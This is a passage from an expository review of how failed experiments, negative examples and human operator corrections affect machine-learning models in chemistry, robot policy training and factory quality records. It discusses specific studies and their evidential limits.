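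A classifier trained only on successes learns to predict success every time, so deleting all the failures would not have provided a fair control. The team could instead have trained several versions with fewer and fewer failures. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cite the comparison as evidence for the value of failed experiments. The comparison is good evidence that a model trained on a laboratory's full records can be useful, but it does not show how much the failures contributed.

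### Noise, selection and reporting

Models trained on published data have predicted reaction yields poorly, and researchers quoted in Chemistry World's *Yield-predicting AI needs chemists to stop ignoring failed experiments* blame chemists' habit of not publishing low yields. In models trained on about 2,000 published nickel-catalysed reactions, the most important features implicitly encoded the scale of the reaction or the type of publication, according to slides from HITS (2024), a research institute in Heidelberg.

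Scale can help predict yield because chemists typically run small preliminary tests and scale up after optimising the conditions, as *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* explains. A model that relied on scale would predict a higher yield for the same reaction just because the chemist planned to make more product. The bearing detectors that recognised individual bearings took a similar shortcut.

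In *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity* (2022), Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues used case studies to examine experimental error, biased choice of experiments and biased reporting of results. They concluded that "negative" examples were of the utmost importance.

Leaving out failures can do more harm than measurement noise, as the two conditions show. Suppose each measured yield is wrong by about 10 percentage points at random. Over 90 successes, most of these errors cancel, and the average is typically off by only one point. Leaving out the failures raises B's average from 16% to 80%, and publishing more successes does not reduce this 64-point error.

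Complete reporting does not solve the separate problem of biased selection. If chemists use B only on easy molecules, for which it succeeds 60% of the time, a full record gives an average yield of 48%. That figure is correct for those molecules but is three times the average for the wider range, on which B succeeds 20% of the time.

### Randomly chosen experiments

Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, measured the effect of biased selection by running experiments that no chemist had chosen. The Haverford team studied metal oxides that form around an amine. In the database where chemists deposit such structures, 17% of the amines account for 79% of the compounds.

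Jia and colleagues tested whether popular amines crystallise more easily than others. They took 27 popular amines and 28 that were unpopular or absent from the database, and planned ten reactions for each, drawing the acidity and the amount of amine at random from a plausible range. At least one reaction produced a crystal good enough to publish for 17 of the popular amines (63%) and 21 of the others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that chemists had settled on the amines that work best.

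The team then trained models to predict the outcomes of reactions that form vanadium borates. One training set contained reactions that chemists had chosen, and the other contained random ones. Both sets covered the same 37 amines and included failures. The team tested the models on 110 more random reactions with 11 new amines, and 41 of these reactions succeeded.

| Training data | Accuracy | AUROC | Successes correctly predicted |
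|---|---|---|---|
| 467 reactions chosen by chemists | 69% | 0.64 | 46% |
| 370 random reactions | 79% | 0.80 | 85% |

The model trained on the chemists' choices was only slightly more accurate than always predicting failure, which would have been right 63% of the time. It also predicted failure too often. The two models gave different predictions for 23 reactions, and each time this model predicted failure while the other predicted success. Sixteen of the 23 succeeded. The random experiments showed that crystals can form over a wide range of pH, but the chemists had run almost all their reactions at pH 8, so the model's training data included little from the rest of that range.

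Both training sets included failures, so this experiment isolates the effect of reaction choice much better than the 2016 trial isolated the value of failures. Even if every failure is recorded, a model will learn little about reactions at pH 5 if nobody runs any.

The test favours the random training set because the test reactions were random too. A laboratory that keeps choosing reactions in its usual way might see a smaller difference. Jia and colleagues also ran 100 new reactions that only one of the two models expected to succeed. For two amines, both models made such predictions, and the model trained on the chemists' choices was right in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 12 of 20 for the model trained on random reactions. For six more amines, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions, and at least one succeeded for each amine. Random experiments therefore seem to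 have widened the range of successes the model could find without making each prediction more reliable.

### Negative data for reaction language models

A chemical language model takes the starting materials of a reaction, written as strings of characters, and predicts the product in the same notation. Griffiths, Schwaller and Lee (2021) point out in *Dataset Bias in the Natural Sciences* that training data without failed reactions bias such models towards predicting a chemical change, even for mixtures that would not react.

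In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on about 396,000 reactions from US patents and adapted it to reactions in which a halogen atom, such as bromine, attaches to a ring-shaped molecule. The difficulty is predicting where on the ring the atom will attach.

They compared two ways of adapting the model. Fine-tuning continued the original training, using only the correct products. Reinforcement learning first trained a separate classifier to distinguish correct products from 748 wrong ones. The language model then proposed products, the classifier scored them, and training made high-scoring products more likely. The table shows how often each version's prediction was correct.

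| Correct reactions in the training set | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 correct reactions, fine-tuning did not improve the original model, and reinforcement learning correctly predicted about six more of the 164 test reactions than fine-tuning did. With 220 correct reactions, fine-tuning did better. A plausible reason is that a correct product shows the model exactly where the atom goes, while a wrong product rules out only one position. If so, negative examples would be most useful when positive ones are scarce.

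However, the team needed more than 22 correct reactions to get the first result, because it used 165 others as a validation set to choose the reinforcement learning settings. The method was also unstable, and on one of five random splits of the data, the classifier had trouble recognising correct products. The team generated the wrong products by moving the halogen atom to an incorrect position, rather than taking them from failed experiments. These products were fairly certain to be wrong because the data set gave the correct position.

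In another test, Toniato and colleagues used measured yields from high-throughput experiments, in which chemists try many combinations of ingredients. They counted any yield above 1% as a success, a threshold they chose only to test the method. Here reinforcement learning was more accurate than fine-tuning on the validation data, by 64.4% to 61.0% with a tenth of the successful reactions and by 89.1% to 87.7% with all of them.

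In this test the team applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, whereas in the halogen test reinforcement learning replaced fine-tuning. The extra stage could explain why the order did not reverse again, so the results do not show that real failures are more useful than generated ones. Trying both stages on the 220 halogen reactions would help to test this explanation. Both tests also changed the training method along with the data, so neither measures the value of the negative examples alone.

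High-throughput experiments are a good source of failures because chemists measure every combination, whether or not it works. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* describes models trained on as many as 100,000 such reactions of one type. The models and PhD-level chemists were each asked to pick out promising reactions. When the models had found half of the successful reactions, 87.1% of their choices were right, compared with 60.8% of the chemists'. Like the 2016 trial, this comparison does not show how well the models would have done with fewer failures in their training data.

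### Invented negatives

Developers who lack records of failed reactions can assume that unreported reactions fail. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Judging Chemical Reaction Practicality From Positive Sample only Learning*, used chemical rules to list reactions that might produce each known product. They removed any that appeared in a collection of 20 million published reactions and labelled the rest as failures.

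They trained one model on these invented failures and another on recorded laboratory failures. Both training sets also included about 1.4 million successful reactions from journals. The table compares each model's scores on test data from the same sources as the training data with its scores on a separate set of laboratory records.

| Failures used in training | Accuracy, same sources | Accuracy of always predicting success, same sources | Accuracy, laboratory records | Failures recognised, laboratory records |
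|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,200 recorded | 99.8% | 99.5% | 61.5% | 14% |
| About 159,000 invented | 98.0% | 89.9% | 64.8% | 41% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 99.8% score, but a program that always predicted success would have scored almost as well because failures were so rare in that test. On the laboratory records, always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time, and neither model did better. These records were a hard test because experienced chemists had expected all the failed reactions to work.

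The model trained on invented failures did better here than the one trained on recorded failures, but it had 22 times as many failures to learn from, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of invented failures. Jiang and colleagues also left out the reaction conditions, assuming that a reaction that fails under one set of conditions fails under all of them. Neither model could therefore have distinguished one set of conditions from another. Adding even a small part of the laboratory records to the training data improved results greatly, which agrees with the earlier evidence for including some data from the setting where the model will be used.

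Jia and colleagues tested 28 less popular amines, of which 12 were absent from the database and 16 were present but unpopular. Since 21 of the 28 produced a good crystal, at least five of the absent amines must have done so. A developer who assumed that absent amines fail would therefore have mislabelled at least five of the 12.

A more cautious method treats unreported reactions as unknown and looks for the ones most likely to fail. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) does this with "spies". In the usual form of this technique, the developer hides some known successes, the spies, among the unknown reactions and trains a classifier to separate the remaining successes from the mixture. The spies' scores show how the classifier scores unrecognised successes, so the developer labels as failures only the unknown reactions that score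 lower than nearly all the spies.

The paper tests its method on high-throughput data with known outcomes, after removing results to imitate the bias of the literature. Adding the inferred failures significantly improved the models. This improvement is better evidence than a high score on invented failures, although the real literature may be biased in ways the simulation did not reproduce. A chemist could also run some of the reactions that a model predicts will fail, as the review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* suggests, and replace the guesses with measurements.

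Chemists can also record unreported failures by repeating the experiments. Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019), in *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, reconstructed a typical series of failed and partly failed attempts to make HKUST-1, a porous crystal. The search ended with conditions that gave the material the highest surface area reported at the time. This approach produces reliable records, but chemists must spend time and money on experiments that other laboratories have probably already done.

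### Failures caused by a bad reagent or poor technique

One objection to training on failures is that "no product" in a notebook can mean that the conditions don't work, that the reagent had absorbed water, or that a student heated the flask for too short a time. A model trained to treat every such entry as evidence against the conditions could learn to avoid good ones. Bisht and colleagues note that chemists rarely write down which reagents behave differently from one supplier to another.

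Repeating a failed experiment can help distinguish bad conditions from a bad reagent or poor technique. Suppose good conditions fail one time in ten for one of the latter reasons, bad conditions always fail, and a chemist initially considers good and bad conditions equally likely. After one failure, the probability that the conditions are bad is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. After two, it is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

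This calculation assumes that the two attempts go wrong independently. If both used the same spoiled bottle, the second failure adds almost no evidence, so a useful repeat needs a new bottle and preferably a different chemist. Repeated failures are less conclusive when a condition is unreliable. Condition B succeeds one time in five, so it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. A chemist who saw those five failures could easily conclude that it never works.

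Recorded details can reveal why reactions failed, so chemists don't have to repeat every one. If the notebook gives batch numbers and every reaction from one bottle failed, including some that normally work, the bottle is the likely cause. Sometimes researchers need other measurements to explain a failure. Ding gives the example of an antibody variant that shows no sign of binding to its target. It may bind weakly, it may have folded badly, or the cells may have produced too little of it. Researchers can gradually tell these explanations apart as they measure the same properties in other variants, if someone kept the original result.

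Whether to remove accidental failures also depends on the model's purpose. A laboratory predicting how many of its own reactions will succeed next month should keep them, because some of those reactions will also fail by accident. A laboratory building a model for others to use should remove as many as it can, because they may reflect local circumstances, such as one student's heating times.

The objection is therefore a good reason to record more about each failure, but not to discard them altogether. Published successes contain errors too. Griffiths and colleagues found patent reactions in which atoms appear or disappear, and they cite solubility values for the drug diclofenac that differ by a factor of 100.

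### Proposals to publish failures

Raber reports in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* that the Haverford team made its database public in 2016 and hoped other scientists would add their failed reactions. Griffiths and colleagues later called for academic chemists to adopt and share electronic notebooks. The HITS slides suggest a smaller step, a drop-down menu in which the chemist must make a statement before closing an experiment. This would take only a few seconds, but a statement about why an experiment failed may be just the chemist's guess.

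The 2026 papers on the subject present arguments rather than tests. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that not publishing failures used to be reasonable because finding a relevant one could take longer than repeating the experiment. Language models can now search such records quickly. Lee proposes sorting failures into flawed methods, sound experiments with negative results, and cases where nobody can tell which applies, and warns that publishing large numbers of unsorted reports could be worse than leaving failures unpublished.

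Lee also proposes an experiment to test whether sorting failures by cause matters. Language models would predict the results of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. Some would see only related successes, some only related failures, and others both, with or without an analysis of why the failures occurred. Lee has not run the experiment and acknowledges that the paper contains no empirical validation. The paper's main evidence from chemistry is the study by Toniato and colleagues, in which the halogen failures were generated and so had no ambiguous causes to sort.

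Ding would keep nearly everything, including failed trials and unexplained anomalies, together with the conditions that produced them, because a record with no use today may help answer a future question. This need not conflict with Lee's warning, since a laboratory can store all its failures and later choose which ones to train on.

Bisht and colleagues are less optimistic about what publication can achieve. They agree that language models lack knowledge of failures, such as battery materials that several groups have tested and quietly abandoned. But they argue that some laboratory skills, such as recognising a curve with the wrong shape, cannot be put into words. If so, publishing every failed experiment would supply only part of what the models lack.

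These arguments give chemists little reason to do the extra work. Lee admits to having no answer to the problems of intellectual property and competition. A company that has spent a year finding out which routes fail may not want to save its competitors that work.

Researchers could test whether training on failed experiments helps, without waiting for chemists to change their habits. They could take a laboratory's complete notebooks, train the same model with different numbers of the recorded failures, and run the reactions that each version recommends. High-throughput data would be easier to obtain, but chemists collect them under unusually uniform conditions, so ordinary notebooks would better test whether failures still help when some of them are due to bad reagents.

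## Operator corrections and failed attempts in robot training

Training a robot policy only on successful demonstrations leaves the same kind of gap as publishing only the chemical reactions that worked. The demonstrations show how to do the task when all goes well, but not how to recover when something goes wrong.

### How small errors build up

Suppose an operator records 200 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a plug into a socket, and the plug approaches almost straight in all of them. When the policy trained on these demonstrations is used, a small error leaves the plug 5 mm to one side. The camera now shows a view that isn't in any demonstration, so the policy's next command is less reliable and may push the plug further off. The policy's own actions cause this distribution shift, so it can happen even when the robot, room and plug are the same as in training.

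Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) worked out how fast such errors can build up. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step costs 1, and the policy errs with probability ε in the states that an expert would visit. If the policy learned by plain imitation, its expected total cost J(π) satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π*) is the expert's cost. One factor of T appears because the first mistake can come at any step, and the other because it can spoil every step that follows. If an expert instead labels the states that the policy itself reaches, the bound becomes linear in T, apart from a remainder that depends on the amount of labelling:

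J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the first bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so every step could be wrong. The second bound is 1 if a mistake affects only the step on which it happens, and 5 if recovery takes five steps. The quadratic bound describes the worst case, but average errors can also grow much faster than the length of the task. A policy that never recovers from its first mistake gets an average of about 0.5 steps wrong in a 10-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task, so making the task ten times as long multiplies the errors by about 70.

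In the linear bound, ε is the error rate in the states that the policy reaches, including those it reaches by mistake, and 1% may be hard to achieve there. If even an expert cannot undo a mistake, as with the dropped glass, u can be as large as T, making the second bound no better than the first.

In DAgger, Ross and colleagues repeatedly run the policy, ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached, and retrain on all the data so far. The expert must always be available. In human-gated correction, an operator watches the robot, takes over when it seems about to fail, and then hands back control. The best-known version, HG-DAgger, trains the policy to imitate these corrections. Human gating is much more practical, but the operator labels only the states where they chose to step in, so the linear bound does not automatically apply.

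Human-gated correction can also repair a policy trained in simulation. In *TRANSIC* (2024), Jiang, Wang and colleagues had operators correct such a policy on a real robot, then used the interventions to train a residual policy, a second network that adjusts the first policy's actions. For example, if the simulation-trained policy commands a 10 mm movement where the operator moves the arm 14 mm, the residual policy learns to add 4 mm.

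The residual policy stays active when the robot is in use, unlike the correction in ASAP. Nobody has to work out whether friction, delay or the camera caused an error, but the operator has to notice it in time and know how to correct it.

### RECAP, step by step

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that the robotics company Physical Intelligence used to improve a vision-language-action model from the same family as π0. RECAP combines operators' corrections with the robot's own successes and failures.

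The robot first attempts the task many times, and an operator takes over in some of the attempts. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is 0 for the last step of a success, a large penalty for the last step of a failure, and −1 for every other step. At any point in a successful attempt, the total future reward is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

The team then trains a value function, a separate network that predicts this total from the camera images and the instruction. It learns from all the attempts collected so far. A low value means the robot is likely to fail or is still far from finishing the task.

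The value function then gives the advantage of each action, which measures how much better things went than expected:

A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Fifty steps take one second. Suppose the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs another 400 steps, and a second later predicts 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction were 380, the advantage would be −30, perhaps because a sleeve had slipped.

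Finally, Amin and colleagues train the policy on all the data, adding the line "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to each example. An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for that task. They usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's new data counted as positive, but allowed only about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow. An action may therefore have to be much better than expected to count as positive.

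The training data can include failures without teaching the policy to repeat them, because the policy learns the robot's actions in positive and negative cases as two separate behaviours and always receives the word "positive" when in use. A failed attempt can supply examples of both, such as a minute of good folding followed by a dropped sleeve.

When the policy is in use, the developer sets the indicator to the behaviour they want. Training on the indicator is therefore not data leakage, even though its true value depends on what happens in the following second and cannot be calculated in advance.

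RECAP labels every action a human operator takes during a correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts, and uses the calculated advantage for the rest of the attempt. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. They acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections do little to make a policy faster.

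### What RECAP achieved

The table compares the final policies with ones fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the same task. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | New attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 without corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput up by 50%, success above 90% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success below 90% |
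| Making a double espresso | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Assembling boxes in a factory | 600 without corrections and 360 with, in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

The box-assembly robot got slower after the first round and improved only after the second, so a team might have wrongly given up after one round. The espresso robot ran for 13 hours straight, which is harder than scoring well on short trials.

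These results show that the whole method works, but not how much the corrections contributed. The T-shirt policy improved without any corrections. For the other tasks, Amin and colleagues do not report a version trained without corrections, or one in which the value function also scored the corrections.

Another experiment tested whether RECAP could remove one mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning without intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence that a robot can unlearn a mistake without human help.

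Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other ways of learning from the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates all the actions but gives those with a low advantage little or no weight. It achieved a reasonable success rate, but the robot was much slower than with RECAP. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, also performed much worse than RECAP, although it normally needs fresh data throughout training and here had to use recorded attempts. Both alternatives started from a model pretrained without the advantage indicator, so this difference in pretraining may explain part of RECAP's better results.

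Physical Intelligence developed the model, chose the tasks and ran the tests, so it has an interest in the outcome. Other teams have since included RECAP, or their own versions of it, in comparisons, but they were promoting competing methods, so their rankings are biased against it.

### When corrections are unreliable

*ROVE* (2026), by XPENG Robotics and three universities, challenges the assumption that operators' corrections are good training examples. To take over the humanoid robot, which had dexterous hands, an operator in a motion-capture system had to match its pose as closely as possible. The operator saw through a virtual-reality headset and had little or no sense of touch. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hand back or spent time getting used to the robot's position.

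ROVE therefore divides each corrected attempt into the robot's own actions, an adaptation stage in which the operator is still adjusting, and a recovery stage in which the task progresses again. It adds a penalty equal to 500 steps at the end of the adaptation stage. The value function then scores everything before that point, including the operator's hesitation, as leading to failure, and scores the recovery separately.

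ROVE also trains its value function to be optimistic. Suppose each step scores −1, and half the recoveries from a certain state take 100 steps while half take 500. An ordinary value function predicts the average, −300. ROVE gives more weight to outcomes that are better than predicted. If they count nine times as much as worse ones, the prediction settles at −140, close to the better recovery. A clumsy recovery then falls further below the prediction, so the policy is less likely to copy it.

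Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. Its average success rate was also higher than RECAP's. HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated, as the operators had. If the hesitation lowered its success rate, imitating only the recovery stage should prevent most of that loss.

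*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied the corrections that operators make. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and controlled it for about 40,000 steps in total. The team judged each action with a value function from a policy trained separately on the same task.

Operators tended to intervene when the robot had made no progress for a while. The robot's last action before an intervention was about as good as its actions at other times, so a method that attributes the intervention to that action may be picking the wrong one.

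The corrections were also worse than the demonstrations people gave from scratch, and they often followed a different strategy from the one the policy eventually learned. A person might grasp an object from the left where the policy had learned to grasp it from the right. Imitating both could leave the policy without a consistent choice between them. This difference may also make the corrections look worse than they were, because a value function learned from one strategy can undervalue another.

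These findings also matter for research that uses simulated operators, which are themselves a form of idealised data. Many of these programs intervene as soon as the robot takes a bad action. Teegavarapu and colleagues wrote one that intervenes when progress stalls, and tests with it ranked only six learning methods, but in the same order as tests with real people. The team had tuned the program on real interventions, but the result suggests that an unrealistic operator can lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

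Q-OIL, their own method, gives the policy a small bonus for actions like the operator's, to guide exploration. An ordinary value function would spread this bonus back to earlier steps, so the policy could learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. A second value function prevents this by ignoring the bonus and supplying all predictions of future reward. As interventions become rarer, the bonus has less influence and the policy learns mainly from the task reward.

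The team used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two-armed tasks and compared it with a method that combined imitation of the corrections with reinforcement learning. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials, while the other method never succeeded. Q-OIL succeeded at pouring coffee beans in 70% of trials and the other method in 30%, but each had only 10 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

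### Using the consistency of corrections

An operator's corrections can be more consistent in some respects than in others. A person guiding a charger into a phone, for example, may always lower the arm by the same amount but turn the wrist differently each time. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this difference in consistency to decide how closely a policy should follow the operator.

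They keep a pretrained policy fixed and train a small residual policy to adjust its actions, as in TRANSIC. A separate correction model predicts what the operator would do and how much the operator's corrections vary in each dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint. Reinforcement learning then improves the residual policy subject to the constraint

(1/D) Σ (a_i − h_i)² / σ_i² ≤ limit

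where D is the number of dimensions, a_i is the policy's action in dimension i, h_i is the predicted correction and σ_i is its predicted spread. In the phone-charging task, the spread was about three times as large for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one. The same departure from the operator's action therefore counts about nine times as much in the consistent joint.

Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other ways of improving the same pretrained policy. RLT is a reinforcement-learning method that also uses corrections but does not measure their consistency. DSRL changes the random noise from which the pretrained policy generates its actions, and uses no corrections. Each method had 90 attempts on the real tasks and 45 on the simulated one. The table shows success rates in percent, from 60 trials per task.

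| Task | Pretrained policy | RLT | DSRL | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0 | 58.3 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Hanging a snack packet | 0.0 | 21.7 | 13.3 | 85.0 |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7 | 73.3 | 31.7 | 90.0 |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 76.7 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| Average | 38.8 | 57.5 | 42.1 | 91.2 |

The snack packet task accounts for much of the lead over RLT. Without it, the averages would be 93.3% for BEE and 69.4% for RLT. RLT also reached 96.7% on phone charging when it had about three times as much data, so BEE's advantage there was that it learned faster. For phone charging and the cloth, the scores cover only the final, delicate phase. The comparison with DSRL mainly shows that corrections are valuable, because DSRL received none.

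Versions of BEE without the correction model, or with a single limit for all dimensions, did much worse on the snack packet. This is better evidence for the idea than the comparison with RLT, which Zhao and colleagues had to rebuild because its code was not public.

Imitating the operator's corrections with DAgger reduced success on phone charging from 90.0% to 63.3%, which agrees with the HG-DAgger results in ROVE.

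Consistent corrections can still be wrong, however. If an operator always overshoots because the controls respond late, the corrections will be consistent and the constraint will hold the policy close to the wrong action. Zhao and colleagues list studying several operators as future work, which would be a useful test because different people may not share the same habits.

Imitating corrections is not always harmful. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-0*, trained a robot to install computer parts such as memory modules and processors. When they adapted their policy on the robot, a version that imitated the interventions performed well throughout. A version based on reinforcement learning started lower and got worse for a while on the memory module before reaching full success. The quality of the corrections may explain the difference from ROVE, since guiding a robot arm is much easier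 than taking over a humanoid's whole body.

### Intervention rate as a measure

Deng and colleagues report how often people intervene, both to measure the human effort that training requires and to evaluate the finished system. This is useful to a factory because a robot that completes 95% of its tasks saves little labour if an operator is constantly at the controls.

Their training method resembles RECAP and labels each moment positive or negative. They rank moments of contact separately from free movement, because a single threshold would mostly select free movement, where progress is fast and easy. Their value function also uses a prediction of the force on the robot, which helps distinguish a clean insertion from a jam at the same depth.

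The table compares this method with AWR on the installation of a disk. Both learned from the same recorded attempts.

| Measure | AWR | Facet-0's method |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 65% |
| Recovery after a failure | 44% | 81% |
| Human intervention | 47% | 24% |

A falling intervention rate is convincing evidence of improvement here because success and recovery rose at the same time. On its own, the rate can fall without any improvement in the robot, because operators who grow used to it may wait longer before stepping in. If people mainly react to stalled progress, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, they may also overlook a robot that is moving quickly towards a mistake.

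In the phone-charging experiment, choosing the method with the lower intervention rate would have given the worse policy. People controlled 7.8% of the training steps with DAgger and 12.2% with BEE, but DAgger's final success rate was 63.3% and BEE's was 100%. Zhao and colleagues warn that these intervention rates are not directly comparable.

A useful report would therefore give the intervention rate alongside the success rate, measured with the same operators and a written rule for when to take over. It would also specify whether the intervention rate was measured during training or in use. BEE's operators still controlled 65% of the steps while it learned to align the cloth, but the finished policy succeeded in 90% of trials without help.

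### Filtering out failures or labelling them

A team that has recorded both successful and failed attempts can delete the failures or keep every attempt and label each one. Suppose a robot has reached the same state 100 times, with a plug slightly out of line. It pushed 80 times, and 40 of those attempts succeeded. The other 20 times it backed off and realigned the plug, and 18 of those attempts succeeded. The table shows what a policy would learn from these attempts if it reproduced its training data exactly.

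| Training data | How often the policy pushes | Success from this state |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 attempts, unlabelled | 80% | 58% |
| The 58 successes only | 69% | 62% |
| All 100, labelled by advantage | Never | 90% |

Filtering barely helps, because pushing was so common that it still accounts for most of the successes. Labelling works much better. The average chance of success from this state is 58%, so pushing, at 50%, gets a negative label and realigning, at 90%, gets a positive one.

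However, the label has to come from the advantage. If the team labelled each attempt only by whether it succeeded, a policy conditioned on "success" would behave exactly like the filtered policy. The failures help because they let the value function learn that pushing works only half the time.

Filtering is simple and does not depend on a value function, which can be wrong. If the cameras cannot show that the plug is out of line, the value function may rate both actions the same, and the labels will be little better than random. Good demonstrations may not need labels at all. Amin and colleagues got slightly better results when they marked every demonstration of the target task as positive. But the ROVE team got better results with its humanoid by judging the demonstrations by advantage than by imitating them all equally. Its demonstrations were probably less consistent, for the same reasons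 as its corrections.

The case for keeping all attempts is that they show the states a policy reaches in use, which are the weak point of plain imitation according to the quadratic bound. Deleting the failures removes many of these states. It also discards the good actions that came before a mistake, while keeping bad actions in attempts that succeeded anyway.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Failure* that labelling a failed attempt does not reveal which action would have worked. If the robot in the example had never tried realigning, no label could have taught it to. The wrong products in the halogen experiment had the same limitation.

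An operator's correction can supply the missing action, but Chen and colleagues generate that action automatically. Their program looks for a similar moment in a successful attempt, uses it to propose several actions, predicts the result of each and keeps the most promising one as a training example. If it finds no moment similar enough, it makes no correction. The average success rate on seven tasks was 81%, compared with 40% for a policy trained on the demonstrations alone. The method relies on past successes, so it probably helps least with tasks that a robot has rarely completed.

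To test whether filtering or labelling works better, a comparison must keep the recorded attempts the same and change only how the policy uses them. ROVE beat a policy that imitated filtered data. RECAP and Facet-0 both beat AWR, which is close to filtering because it gives poor actions so little weight. All three results favour labelling, but each winning method was tested by its own developers and differed from its rival in more than the label. For example, Facet-0's value function used contact forces, and ROVE's also learned from videos of people.

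The comparisons do not test a third option, which is to keep the failures without labels. In the plug example this gives the worst result, because the policy imitates good and bad actions alike. A larger and more varied data set might make up for some of that, since co-training shows that imperfect simulated data can help. The evidence for RECAP therefore does not support simply adding unlabelled failed attempts to the training set.

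This would be easy to test with RECAP. Amin and colleagues randomly omit the indicator from 30% of the training examples, so the network also learns to imitate all the data without it. Running the network once with the indicator set to "positive" and once without it would show how much the indicator contributes. A fair test of filtering would require a second policy, trained from the same starting point on only the successful attempts and the corrections.

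## Yield loss and operator actions in factory records

Factories keep records mainly to run the plant and account for costs, so a developer often has to reconstruct who did what to which batch, and why. A robotics team, by contrast, can plan its recordings to show when an operator took over and whether the attempt succeeded.

### What plants record

A plant's archive stores process signals such as temperatures and flows, along with alarms and changes to setpoints (the controllers' target values). Other systems usually hold the scrap and rework counts and the maintenance history. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes an experimental plant with unusually complete records. The plant stores all sensor data every second, and an electronic journal links each run to the feed mixture, the version of the plant used, any anomalies and anonymised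 information about the operators.

Operators' actions are often harder to find. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) points out that plants log manual interventions but rarely analyse them, and that the way one gas producer recorded its data made it difficult to extract meaningful measures of behaviour. *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (2024) notes that control-room operators try to log each task as it happens but do not write down everything they do.

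### Rare and missing failure labels

*SECOM* (2008), a public data set from a semiconductor production line, has 1,567 examples with 591 features each. Only 104 examples (6.6%) failed the line test, and some features have many missing values. The best of its simple baseline models caught 59% of the failures and correctly passed 74% of the rest. It would therefore flag about 445 examples, of which one in seven had failed. A modern model may do better, but it would still have only 104 failures to learn from.

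A wafer map shows which chips on a semiconductor wafer passed and which failed, and a pattern such as a ring or a scratch can help an engineer find the cause of the failures. WM-811K, a public collection, contains 811,457 of these maps, but only 172,950 (21%) have labels. About 25,000 of the labelled maps, or roughly 15%, show a failure pattern. If the unlabelled maps had patterns at the same rate, a developer who treated them all as free of patterns would mislabel about 93,000.

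Quality measurements are also incomplete, because semiconductor plants measure only some of their wafers. According to *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026), many studies discard samples with missing values, although one unpublished study found that filling in those values improved accuracy. Discarding these samples is especially risky if sensors tend to stop recording when a machine is malfunctioning.

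Records of stoppages often lack a usable cause. Hedman, Subramaniyan and Almström (2016), in *Analysis of Critical Factors for Automatic Measurement of OEE*, examined loss records from 884 machines in 23 companies. Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) is 100% for a machine that makes only good parts at full speed for all of its scheduled time, and the average in the study was 65%. The team could not classify almost half of the recorded losses because the loss categories were missing or poorly described.

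*Production Data Analytics* (Subramaniyan, 2015), a master's thesis on the same data, gives "reason missing", "other" and "not decoded stop" as examples of these descriptions. Unclassified losses took up 19% of scheduled production time, compared with 5% for equipment failure. The data included the total time lost to each cause but not when each stop occurred, so a developer could not have matched the stops to sensor signals.

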